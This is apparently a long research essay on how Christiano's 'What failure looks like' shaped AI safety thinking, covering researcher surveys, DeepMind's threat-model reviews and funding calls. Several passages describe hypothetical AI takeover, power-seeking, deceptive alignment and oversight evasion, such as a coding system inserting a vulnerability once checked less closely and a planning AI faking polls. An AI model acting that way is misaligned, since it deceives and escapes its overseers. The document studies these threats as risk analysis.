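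Researchers also disagreed about what recent technical results implied. AI Impacts had heard people cite AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi with a single method, as a discontinuity. It had not investigated the claim, but said that confirming it would make further jumps around AGI more likely. Others thought deep learning might already be the one simple algorithm needed for intelligence and that only hardware was missing, and some of them expected a jump for that reason. Yudkowsky watched the same systems improve as Christiano did, yet in September 2021 he was still objecting to "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage in a discussion the two later published. Evidently, people needed an argument or a prior inclination as well as the results to reach Christiano's conclusion.

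Deep learning may have mattered more through the people it brought in. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early report by a charity evaluator on whether to fund the area, cited substantial recent progress in machine learning among the reasons to take it seriously. Garfinkel's colleague suggested that machine learning's successes had produced more people with that background, who tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. Shah objected that he, Gleave and Christiano had started in other parts of computer science, and he suspected they had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. The colleague accepted the correction for those three but still thought that more people with machine learning backgrounds were arriving.

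### Christiano's influence before the essay

Publication dates don't reliably show who influenced whom, because Christiano wrote several of the earlier pieces himself. The table lists the main developments and their links to him.

| Date | What happened | Link to Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson argues against FOOM | None apparent |
| May and August 2014 | Posts on capital and on the three impacts of machine intelligence | His own writing |
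| From 2015 | AI Impacts studies jumps in past technologies | Grace and Christiano pointed readers to each other's work in 2018 |
| Summer 2017 | Staff at key organisations talk of a replacement for the older model, as Garfinkel's colleague recalled | His alternative had been under discussion since at least 2016 |
| 23–24 February 2018 | AI Impacts' review and "Takeoff speeds" | One is his, and Grace wrote that he had "basically the same idea at the same time" |
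| 2018 | Garfinkel's London talk | Garfinkel later called "Takeoff speeds" influential |
| January 2019 | Drexler's report and Ngo's list | Ngo's list included aligning AI built with existing methods, a problem Christiano had written about |
| 17 March 2019 | "What failure looks like" | His own writing |
| 25 May 2019 | Adamczewski describes the shift | Names him and Grace as its proponents |

Much of the discussion also took place out of public view. Grace started her collection of arguments because the evidence "often seems to live in personal conversations". Christiano first posted his summary of "Takeoff speeds" on Facebook. Ngo thanked several researchers and DeepMind's safety team for feedback on his list, so some of the field had read it before he published. A commenter guessed that Adamczewski's paper had already been discussed at length in a private Google document, and felt discouraged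 from commenting. Garfinkel recorded a long interview on the classic arguments about a year before Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published it in July 2020 as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

Funders also formed their views through informal conversations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and became a major funder of AI safety, listed many such conversations with its advisers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt among the sources for its early report. Garfinkel's colleague remembered a less healthy version of this from 2016, when people tried to interpret cryptic remarks that someone had heard third-hand from a presumed authority.

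Because so much was said in private, someone having doubts by 2017 is little evidence against Christiano's influence. Stronger evidence comes from people who reached a similar position without him. Hanson certainly did, and Brian Tomasik probably did. Tomasik was writing on takeoff speeds before 2016, and *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, his long essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, has a section on whether AI will be more like the economy than like robots. Grace's case is less clear. According to Garfinkel, she had written a good critique of the classic arguments more than a decade before 2020, but by 2018 she and Christiano were clearly exchanging ideas.

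The dates suggest that almost all of the arguments came before the essay, as did a good part of the change in belief among researchers at the main organisations. It is far less certain how much of that earlier change was due to Christiano, though he seems to have contributed more than anyone else. The essay had the most room to change minds among people outside those conversations, such as niplav, who read it long after it came out.

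## What the 2021 survey of researchers shows

In August 2020, seventeen months after Christiano published "What failure looks like", Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers to find out what the field thought beyond the views people had volunteered in essays, interviews and forum comments. They posted a summary of the answers in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Two of the survey's five scenarios came from Christiano's essay.

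Such surveys are rare. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), which lists the surveys its compilers knew about, includes six of AI experts but only two of specialists in AI safety and governance. The other specialist survey, Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), covered total risk but not individual scenarios. Later surveys, including the one Field (2025) reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came too late to measure opinion soon after the essay.

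### The questionnaire

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. They sought people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Some recipients worked independently, and the rest worked at about a dozen organisations, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The survey did not include OpenAI, where the colleagues most likely to have heard Christiano's arguments in person worked.

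Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was, assuming that an existential catastrophe "due to AI" had happened. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

| Scenario | What the respondents read, in short |
|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (labelled "Superintelligence") | A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what humans value |
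| Influence-seeking (Part II of Christiano's essay) | Developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence. Once capable enough, the AIs fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
| Measurement (Part I) | AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of the ones humans care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future |
| War | Humans fight a war that AI made possible or worse, and their deliberate actions cause the catastrophe |
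| Misuse | One or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by misusing AI on purpose, outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

The survey's description of the measurement scenario excluded any case in which a sudden takeover or the influence-seeking scenario also occurred. But Christiano conceded that an outright takeover would soon follow Part I, so it is unclear where a respondent who fully agreed with him should have put the probability of that outcome.

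The term "due to AI" was also very broad, covering any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included outcomes in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall far short of their potential. A LessWrong reader noticed that the term also seemed to cover a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. One of the survey's authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions.

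### The answers

The five named scenarios received similar shares, with medians between 10% and 12.5%, while "other" had a median of 20%. The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

Although these figures are similar, individual answers varied widely. For each scenario, at least one person gave a share of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. The middle half of the answers for sudden takeover ran from 5% to 20%. To judge the size of the disagreement, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett compared it with an extreme case in which respondents split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Answers would then have been about 28 percentage points from the mean, on average. For sudden takeover the actual distance was 13 points, nearly half as much.

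The respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, meaning they had picked answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die.

The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future: sudden takeover, influence-seeking and measurement. The medians for the individual scenarios add up to less, at most 37.5%, because respondents favoured different scenarios. If three people each give 40% to a different scenario and 5% to the other two, the median for every scenario is 5%, but everyone's total is 50%.

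The average probability was 16% for sudden takeover, 16% for Christiano's influence-seeking scenario and 18% for his measurement scenario. His two scenarios together therefore received about twice as much probability as sudden takeover. About half of the probability went to war, misuse and other scenarios that his essay was not about. Even if researchers had once put nearly all of their probability on sudden takeover, his essay could directly account for only part of the shift.

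When Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, Clarke posted the correlations, which were weak at most. If the essay had created a group of readers who accepted it as a whole, people who gave a high share to Part I would probably also have given a high share to Part II. The weak correlations are only slight evidence against such a group, because Clarke thought the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones.

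### How the list of scenarios shaped the result

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose the five scenarios because these had been the most prominent in earlier discussions. The essay had clearly changed the field's shared vocabulary. Within seventeen months of its publication as a blog post, the three researchers considered both halves of it standard positions, alongside Bostrom's book and writing on war and misuse from 2016 and 2018.

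The same choice makes the shares harder to interpret. Respondents who had thought about AI risk for an hour had to put a number on each of Christiano's categories, even if they had never sorted the risk that way. With six options, a respondent who had no idea would give each about 17%, very close to the average for every named scenario. Christiano's essay filled two of the six places, so an equal split would give it 33%, and it received 34%. If Parts I and II had been a single option, an equal split would have given it 20%.

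Few respondents can have split their answers evenly across the scenarios, since 96% gave 10% or less to at least one. But unsure respondents may start from an even split and adjust it in different directions, in which case the average would stay close to even. The median confidence was 2 out of 6, so this is a real possibility. The two-to-one ratio between Christiano's scenarios and the sudden takeover may therefore be due more to how the form listed the scenarios than to how persuasive he was.

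The one-hour rule may also have helped the newer scenarios. Almost everyone in the field, including sceptics, had spent an hour on the sudden-takeover story, whereas those who had spent an hour on the measurement scenario had probably found it interesting. Clarke (2021), in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, warned similarly that people who have thought about a scenario for longer are likely to take it more seriously.

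Clarke openly lists many regrets about the survey. The scenarios overlapped, as several respondents pointed out. The team had tested the questions on about ten people beforehand, but one tester would ask for a change to how exclusive the scenarios were and the next would ask to undo it. Terms such as "existential catastrophe" were vague enough that respondents may have been answering different questions without anybody noticing. The team did not register its hypotheses in advance, and reviewers judged its first set of conclusions to be flawed.

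Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, saw results that the public summary left out. He was surprised that war and misuse did not rank above a sudden takeover, because people could do great harm with AI before any of the stranger possibilities arrived. He also noted that researchers tended slightly to worry more about their own subject. Policy researchers leaned towards war and misuse, and technical researchers towards failures of optimisation, by something like 15% against 10%. If so, hiring more policy researchers will lower the field's average share for sudden takeover even if no one changes their mind.

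His conclusion that concerns had "diversified a lot" describes a trend, which a survey run once can't show. According to the survey report, though, almost all of the scenarios other than the sudden takeover had become salient only in the previous four years or so. The only other support is a single question about how respondents' views had changed.

### The 69%

The main evidence that turnover was not the only cause is that 69% of respondents, about 52 people, had lowered their estimate for a sudden takeover since their first year in AI safety or governance. Even if none of the 60 researchers who did not reply had lowered theirs, those 52 would be 39% of everyone who was sent the survey.

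The sample probably makes the change look somewhat larger than it was. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, where people were most likely to have kept the older view. In Bensinger's survey, 5 out of 27 worked there. If MIRI staff had been equally common among Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents, and none of those staff had lowered their estimates, the share of respondents who had lowered their estimates would be a little under 60%.

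A bigger problem is that nobody recorded what these respondents believed in their first year, so the 69% compares their current estimates with their memories. Graham and Coppock's warning about asking people how their views have changed applies here.

Respondents' starting points also differ. A respondent who joined in 2010 and changed her mind in 2016 counts the same as one who joined in 2018 and changed her mind after reading Christiano. Garfinkel's colleague remembered talk of a replacement for the older model as early as 2017, and the 69% includes every drop from that period. To test the essay's influence, the survey would have needed to measure how much of the change happened after March 2019.

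The survey team had planned to report which arguments had motivated researchers to work on AI risk, and divided the arguments into "general" and "specific" ones. Some respondents disagreed with the distinction or misunderstood it, and Clarke wrote that the team could draw no clear conclusions. Clarke came to think that people's reasons are too idiosyncratic for such categories, and that interviews might have been better. An interviewer can follow a person's reasoning, and the field is so small that interviewing a large part of it might have taken less time than perfecting a questionnaire.

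The individual answers might still allow a rough test of the essay's influence. Some respondents presumably skipped Christiano's scenarios because they had not thought about them for an hour. If those people lowered their estimates for a sudden takeover as often as everyone else, the essay was probably not the main reason for the change. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had promised that only they would see the individual answers, and they have not published the comparison.

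### How a share can fall while the risk stays the same

The survey report adds a caution about the 69%. Respondents may have come to think some other scenario was more likely to happen first, without finding a fast takeoff or the rest of the sudden-takeover story any less plausible. The estimates are conditional shares, so raising one scenario's share lowers the combined share of the others.

A researcher might put the total risk at 10%, half of it from a sudden takeover. If she then reads "What failure looks like" and gives 2.5% to each of two scenarios she had not considered, her total rises to 15%. The sudden takeover's share falls from one half to one third, though its absolute risk is still 5%.

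A second researcher with the same starting point is persuaded that sudden jumps are unlikely, so she halves her estimate for a sudden takeover and keeps her other estimates the same. The sudden takeover's share of her total also falls to a third. The share falls to a third for a third researcher too, who keeps the total at 10% and moves some of it from the sudden takeover to other scenarios.

| | Sudden takeover | Everything else | Total risk | Share of sudden takeover |
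|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Adds new scenarios | 5% | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| Doubts the old scenario | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 33% |
| Moves risk between scenarios | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10% | 33% |

All three would report a lower share, so a reader who saw only the shares could not tell them apart. Only the second and third have become less worried about the danger Bostrom described. The essay influenced the first too, but like Wei Dai, she has added to the older story without giving it up.

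This was probably common. A researcher who joined before 2016 had one well-developed scenario to think about, so its share in her mind may have been close to 100%. Any new scenario she took seriously would lower that share, whoever had written about it.

The published summary leaves unclear whether the 69% is about shares or overall probabilities. Respondents probably had shares in mind, because the other questions about scenarios were conditional. If so, the first researcher would count among the 69%.

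If respondents were thinking of overall probabilities, she almost certainly would not have reported a change of mind. Other catastrophes can lower the overall probability of a sudden takeover only by happening first and preventing it. Even if her two new scenarios, with a combined probability of 5%, always came first, the probability of a sudden takeover would fall only from 5% to about 4.75%. On this reading, the survey paper's explanation hardly works, and most of the 69% must have come to doubt the sudden takeover itself.

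### Total risk and Bensinger's survey

Total risk would help to distinguish the three researchers in the table, because it rises for the first, falls for the second and stays the same for the third. When Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about it, the average answer was 23% and the median was 10%. For a catastrophe within the next 50 years, the average was 12% and the median was 5%. According to Astral Codex Ten, individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

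Alexander concluded from this that even people working on alignment mostly put the chance of unaligned AI driving humans extinct at about 10%. That overstates their worry, because the 10% also covered war, misuse and catastrophes that people survive. A respondent who gave the median answer to each question would have put the risk from misaligned AI at around 5% and the risk from a sudden takeover at around 1%.

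These results lack an earlier figure for comparison. Bensinger's survey comes closest because he wrote down a prediction in 2017, after talking it over with a researcher he trusted outside MIRI. He predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see a greater than 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future.

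In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and how likely this was to happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and answers to the second ranged from 2% to 98%.

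Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from the organisations Bensinger had named in his prediction, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% to the first question. He thought the gap between this and his 80% figure partly reflected changes in the field since 2017 and partly cast doubt on his original claim. A fall from 80% to 58% would suggest that many researchers had come to doubt the older story and had not just added new ones to it. But the 80% was one person's guess about his colleagues' views, and the survey figure would have passed 80% if five more of the 19 had given more than 10%.

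The two surveys' results also differ. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted catastrophes from war and misuse as well as from misaligned AI, so their median should have been higher than Bensinger's, but it was 10%, against 20% and 30% for his two questions. The two teams discussed why in the comments under Bensinger's results. MIRI staff, whose median answer to his second question was 70%, made up a much larger part of his sample, but the median among respondents from the other organisations was still 26%.

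Bensinger pointed to the answer forms as a possible explanation for the difference. His form had a blank to fill in, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's listed fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. His respondents may also have been influenced by knowing that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high. Whatever the explanation, two surveys of overlapping groups, nine months apart, produced medians that differ by a factor of two or three, so a researcher who wants to show that opinion has moved would have to ask the same people the same questions twice.

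Some comments from Bensinger's respondents are more informative than the medians. One person answered 10% and 5%, and explained the 10% by citing coordination failures that a huge research effort might prevent, including nuclear war and the "production web", a scenario that Critch had published only weeks earlier. The same person said the 5%, for AI systems that do not do what people want, was partly anchored on things they had said a year or two before. This researcher had quickly added a new failure story to a list of dangers, but the 5% estimate had stayed about the same.

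Another respondent, who worked at OpenAI and had been in the field for about six years, answered mostly from estimates they had been pondering for years, and noticed that these had not moved significantly in about the last two. Christiano's essay came out in the spring of 2019, two years before May 2021. One person's estimate of total risk doesn't show how they divide that risk between scenarios, but it does show that someone at Christiano's own workplace could go through the essay's most influential period without a noticeable change in overall worry.

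In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riche, tried to derive priorities from the scenario survey by matching each scenario to the kind of work that would prevent it, and calculated that improving cooperation would be about half as important as solving the hard version of alignment. Clarke replied that the respondents had been very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that no field of work corresponds to exactly one scenario, because some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

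## Following the essays into research agendas, funding calls and lab documents

No field of work corresponds to exactly one scenario, as Clarke told Riche, so a lab's experiments can't show whether "What failure looks like" changed what its researchers do. Published plans are a better guide, because labs and funders sometimes explain why they chose one project over another, and may name the essay.

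Some citations are better evidence than others that an essay influenced the work citing it. A passing mention is weak evidence, because the author could delete it and change nothing else. A citation is stronger evidence when the author takes a definition, scenario or term from the essay and relies on it. The strongest evidence is a citation that gives the essay as the reason for a project.

Citations of Christiano's "What failure looks like" are easy to miss because the essay goes by several names. Shah's newsletter used its earlier title, "More realistic tales of doom", and researchers at DeepMind shorten the current title to WFLL and call the two parts "Christiano 1" and "Christiano 2". Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, credit Christiano with a threat model named "you get what you measure",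 the heading of Part I.

LessWrong and related forums also list the posts that link to each essay. The list under *What failure looks like* has more than 80 entries, some of them duplicates of posts that appeared on two forums. It gives the date of each link but not why the author linked to the essay, so each link gets only the lowest grade, though some may deserve a higher one.

On 8 May 2019, seven weeks after Christiano published his essay, a post linking to it proposed that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, work on aligning recommender systems. These programs choose which videos or news people see, and one that optimizes for clicks is a small version of the measurement scenario. Seven weeks is a short time to go from reading an essay to proposing a new area of work, so the thinking behind the post probably began before the essay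 appeared.

### DeepMind's review of threat models

On 1 November 2022, Zac Kenton, Rohin Shah and six colleagues on DeepMind's AGI safety team published two posts. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarised ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, including both parts of Christiano's essay and Critch's 2021 story. *Clarifying AI X-risk* categorised these accounts and described the threat model the team found most plausible. The stated aim was to help the team generate research projects and choose between them. Few other groups have assessed Christiano's scenarios for that purpose and published the results.

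In the slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah had already split a threat model into a development model, which explains how people get to AGI, and a risk model, which explains how AGI then leads to catastrophe. The older picture of AI as a utility maximiser, a machine that pursues one measure as far as it can, had a risk model that suggested solutions, such as building machines that optimise less hard, but nobody could say how likely such a machine was. With deep learning, researchers could see how AGI might come about but not which danger to guard against. Shah thought the field had no compelling example that combined a development model with a risk model, although Christiano's essay had tried to provide one.

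The DeepMind team sorted the ten accounts by what goes wrong technically and by how that leads to catastrophe. One technical cause is specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour and the system exploits the mistake. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to competently pursue something unintended in new situations. Catastrophe can then follow from a misaligned AI seeking power, or from complicated interactions between many systems that society depends on and can't easily stop.

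Part II of Christiano's essay went into the largest category, where both technical causes contribute and the AI seeks power. Part I shared a category with Critch's production web, where specification gaming leads to catastrophe through many interacting systems. The team judged each account by its usefulness for choosing alignment projects:

| Story | What the team liked | What it objected to |
|---|---|---|
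| Measurement scenario (Part I) | Developers already train AI on feedback that is easy to measure, and similar failures are visible in science and social media | Society might end up little worse than one run by shareholders and corrupt officials, and people helped by AI might fix the problem |
| Influence-seeking scenario (Part II) | It needs little more than larger versions of existing systems, and a power-seeking system could game whatever test its trainers used | Christiano did not specify which systems fail or why training would find a deceptive strategy, and governments could keep humans in charge of the military |
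| Production web (Critch) | It resembles existing problems, such as those with fossil fuel companies | Commenters thought it would not threaten human existence if each AI system were aligned with its own user |

The team analysed a version of Part I without power-seeking, although Christiano's comments suggested that he had imagined AI systems seeking power there too. This version differed most from the other accounts and matched how many people already understood the story. The team found it less believable that humans would fail to fix the problem when no AI was working against them. Its main objection was therefore to the common reading of Part I, which Christiano had already called misleading.

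To choose its own threat model, the team asked what would most likely have happened if misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe. In its answer, developers reach AGI by scaling up deep learning and fine-tuning the resulting models with human feedback, without many more fundamental breakthroughs. Training produces a system that plans towards a goal its designers did not intend and seeks power to achieve it. The system hides this from its designers, and important people fail to understand the warning signs.

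As in Part II, ordinary training produces a system that seeks power and behaves well for as long as that benefits it, while society reacts too weakly to early failures. The team left out Christiano's ending, in which a war or cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures across an automated economy. It had complained that the essay was too vague for anyone to judge how likely such a cascade was.

DeepMind's researchers thought the closest published account was Ajeya Cotra's story from earlier in 2022, "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". In it, one company trains a single model called Alex on many tasks, using human feedback and only the most basic precautions. Alex learns to look good to its evaluators, and once many copies are at work and human control slips, it has reason to seize power. The team praised Cotra's clear assumptions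 and her detailed explanation of how training could produce deception. Her account is also a failure story, so the genre did help a major lab describe the danger, but it starts with one model in one company, which is closer to Bostrom's setting than to Christiano's.

The team would probably have chosen a similar threat model without Part II. Four other accounts in the same category, by Cotra, Ngo, Shah and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, reach much the same conclusion, although Ngo's links to Christiano's essay, so the five are not fully independent. In a note on Carlsmith's argument, the team also wrote that it had been worried about power-seeking ten years earlier, which would be around 2012, before Christiano's essay appeared.

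Part I and Critch's story could have mattered more, because the team admitted that it had hardly analysed catastrophes caused by many interacting systems. It put question marks in its table for the missing combinations and said it would be interesting to see threat models that filled them. The team's list of its own posts, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), shows no sign that it filled them itself. The list includes two posts on the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalise far beyond the methods used to align it, leaving a system that can threaten the world more or less single-handedly. Three years after Christiano's essay, the team was still working on a threat model close to the sudden takeover.

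### DeepMind's plan in 2025

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind planned to prevent severe harm from AGI. They kept the 2022 split between specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and they were most concerned about deceptive alignment. In one of their examples, developers reward a coding system according to how many of its changes they accept. The system learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. When people later check it less closely, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it add code without oversight.

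The paper cites eleven works with Christiano as first author, but not "What failure looks like". Informality can't be the reason, since one of the eleven is a comment on a forum post. Jacobs's point about good records applies here. Shah and his colleagues knew the essay and cited Christiano freely, so they probably did not think their case needed it.

Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" matters more to the plan. One of the paper's five core assumptions is that general AI capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them, even if progress becomes very fast in calendar time. If that holds, the lab can test and correct its safety methods on current systems and prepare for the next few steps, without having to be ready for an arbitrarily powerful AI. Shah and colleagues cite Christiano's 2018 post and Grace's review for the conclusion that most arguments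 for a discontinuity are weak. "Takeoff speeds", an argument without a story, therefore supports the lab's approach, but the failure story that followed it does not appear in the paper.

Shah and colleagues do cite Critch's 2021 story in a discussion of "structural risks", meaning harms that nobody intends and that no single person or system causes. They cite it, along with "Gradual Disempowerment" and a book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, for the possibility of "a gradual loss of control for humanity". They leave structural risks out of their plan because preventing them often takes new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create. That reason concerns who should do the work, so we can't infer much from it about how likely they think Critch's scenario is.

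### Funders and research groups

The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) write-up describes grants totalling $415,697 to 13 recipients, five months after Christiano's essay. The version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that October links to the essay, but the fund's managers usually gave other reasons for their choices. For two researchers working independently on AI safety, Alex Zhu mentioned promising research directions, their ability and the good opinion of people at MIRI, the organisation most attached to the older picture. Another manager, Oliver Habryka, said the fund could mostly only choose among the people who applied. So even a manager convinced by the essay could do little to start a project based on it. One of Habryka's grants gave $20,000 to a writer of fiction about existential risks, because he thought such fiction was a promising and neglected way to explain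 difficult ideas.

Six years later Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical work in 21 areas. One section described the threat models that had shaped the choice of areas, and the call warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to them. Open Philanthropy worried that AI systems might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers after gaining influence in the economy, government or the military. It also worried that human feedback would stop working once AI could deceive the people giving it, and for this it cited work by Dario Amodei, Ngo and Cotra. The section does not cite Christiano's essay as a reason for its threat models, though such a citation would belong there. The list of research areas does include Bostrom's "treacherous turns", eleven years after his book.

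A separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes the 21 areas in detail, and its forum version links to Christiano's essay, "What failure looks like". The essay may also have reached Open Philanthropy indirectly, through a work by Ngo that it cited. That work is almost certainly "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which links to the essay in both its August 2022 version and its major rewrite of January 2023. Ngo had doubted the essay's last step, though, and had been asking for better threat models before the essay appeared.

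The Alignment of Complex Systems group, which Jan Kulveit founded in Prague, linked to the essay when it announced itself in June 2022. The case passes a hoop test for influence, because Kulveit commented under the essay in 2019 and so knew it before he started the group. But someone already interested in interactions among many systems would be especially likely to read and comment on the essay, so his comment doesn't establish that it prompted his interest.

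Sometimes the agenda came before the story. *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) appeared in June 2020, nine months before Critch published his production web story. It examined 29 research directions for their value to human survival and gave each a "scenario-driven" motivation. Critch's story may have won the agenda new supporters, but it can't have been why he wrote it. Christiano's research also preceded his essay. In 2018 he, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a way to train AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly, which addresses much the same problem as Part I of the essay. The essay gave readers a reason to care about work he was already doing.

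### Curricula

Courses introduce the essay to students who have usually not settled on a threat model. The AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, announced in October 2021, links to it, as does the strategy curriculum published in March 2024 by MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Students are normally expected to read the texts linked in a curriculum. At least one university group also had the essay on its syllabus, and the career advisers at 80,000 Hours linked to it in their August 2022 article on preventing an AI catastrophe.

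Newcomers who encounter the influence-seeking scenario in a course learn it as one of the standard ways AI could go wrong, alongside sudden takeover, and may never think of it as one person's proposal.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in August 2020, more than a year before the October 2021 announcement, so curricula can't explain the change they found. Organisers also chose the essay partly because the field already considered it important, so the courses may have done more to keep its scenarios in circulation than to make them popular.

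### How the documents use the essays

The table grades only what each document clearly does with the essays, so a bare link counts as a passing mention.

| Document | What it does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, August 2019 grants | Forum version links to Christiano's essay | Passing mention |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, 2021 | Links to the essay | Passing mention, probably a reading |
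| Launch of the Alignment of Complex Systems group, 2022 | Links to the essay | Passing mention |
| "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", 2022 and 2023 | Both versions link to the essay | Passing mention |
| *Threat Model Literature Review*, 2022 | Describes Christiano's "two other stories of AI catastrophe" and Critch's production web | Source of a definition |
| DeepMind, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, 2022 | Puts "Christiano2" in the same category as the team's own threat model | Source of a definition |
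| MATS strategy curriculum, 2024 | Links to the essay | Passing mention, probably a reading |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Cite Critch on "a gradual loss of control" and do not cite Christiano's essay | Passing mention (Critch only) |
| Open Philanthropy, guide to research areas, 2025 | Forum version links to the essay, but the call's section on motivations does not cite it | Passing mention |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Credit Christiano with the threat model "you get what you measure" | Source of a definition |

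No document in the table clearly gives either story as the reason for a project. The closest case involves a later failure story, "Gradual Disempowerment", which Sharma and colleagues present in their introduction as background to their study.

### Why citations don't settle it, and influence without them

Even a higher grade would not show whether the essay changed anyone's mind. One member of the DeepMind team might have been convinced by Part II in 2019, while another had feared power-seeking AI since 2012 and was glad to find it well described. Both would include the essay in a literature review and summarise it in the same words. To tell them apart, one would need to know what each was working on in early 2019 and whether they stopped. A citation shows only that the author knew the essay when writing the document, which could be years after any change of mind.

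An essay can also influence researchers who never cite it. People forget where they first met an idea, especially if they learned it in a course or from a colleague. Christiano's colleagues at OpenAI, for example, could have adopted his view of the danger in conversation and had no reason to cite a blog post for it.

A document that resembles a failure-story essay is weak evidence of the essay's influence, because both may draw on the same earlier source. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly, from "active" loss of control, in which the systems undermine human control. The passive version closely resembles Part I of Christiano's essay, but the report traces worries about losing control to thinkers such as I. J. Good and Norbert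 Wiener, who wrote decades before Christiano. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction and cites the report several times in the same section, so the two documents should not count as independent signs of Christiano's influence.

Shared unusual details are better evidence of influence than shared general themes. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an AI planning a city decides it knows what residents really want, fabricates polls showing support for its plan and hides negative feedback. This resembles the police systems in Part I that suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. But anyone who thought briefly about an AI judged by public approval might come up with faked approval independently.

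Scholars of old manuscripts work out which copies descend from which by looking for shared errors, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. The version of Part I without power-seeking could be used the same way. An agenda that describes AI systems pursuing easily measured goals until humans lose their say, without any AI seeking power, may owe more to Christiano's readers than to his own view, whether or not it cites him. The test works less well for documents written after 2025, because "Gradual Disempowerment" also describes a loss of control without a takeover.

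Some agendas have too many authors for any such test. For a list of research directions published in 2025, Anthropic asked the members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought important, then sorted the answers into categories. A team member who had read Christiano's essay as a student could have contributed a problem it suggested without remembering where the idea came from.

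## What researchers say the essays did to their views

People rarely explain in a research plan what changed their minds. They are more likely to do so in a comment under an essay, and comments are dated and usually have a name attached. By 2025, 31 people besides Christiano had commented on *What failure looks like*. Only one of them, Richard Ngo, reported that reading it had changed one of his probability estimates. He said he now thought Christiano's scenario was less likely.

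Several others wrote about their views without mentioning a change. Some of these comments date from 2019, and others come from LessWrong's 2019 Review, in which users nominated, reviewed and then voted on that year's posts. The results came out on 1 February 2021.

| Who | When | What they wrote | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | 2019 | The essay and the discussion under it were good, and the discussion clarified his thinking | It moved him a little, in an unstated direction |
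| Tobias Baumann | 2019 | He agreed that the "stereotyped image" was not the likeliest failure, but doubted that AI would make the problems Christiano described worse | He already held part of the view |
| Virgil Kurkjian | 2019 | Kurkjian had written about the early stages of what Christiano "aptly" called getting what you can measure | It put a view into words |
| Donald Hobson | 2019 | A superintelligence could arrive at any time and make the slow story irrelevant | It did not move him |
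| Richard Ngo | 2020 or early 2021 | He was lowering his credence in the influence-seeking scenario | It moved him the other way |
| Zack Davis | 2019 Review | Part II made sense now, though it had not on a first reading | It changed Davis's understanding |
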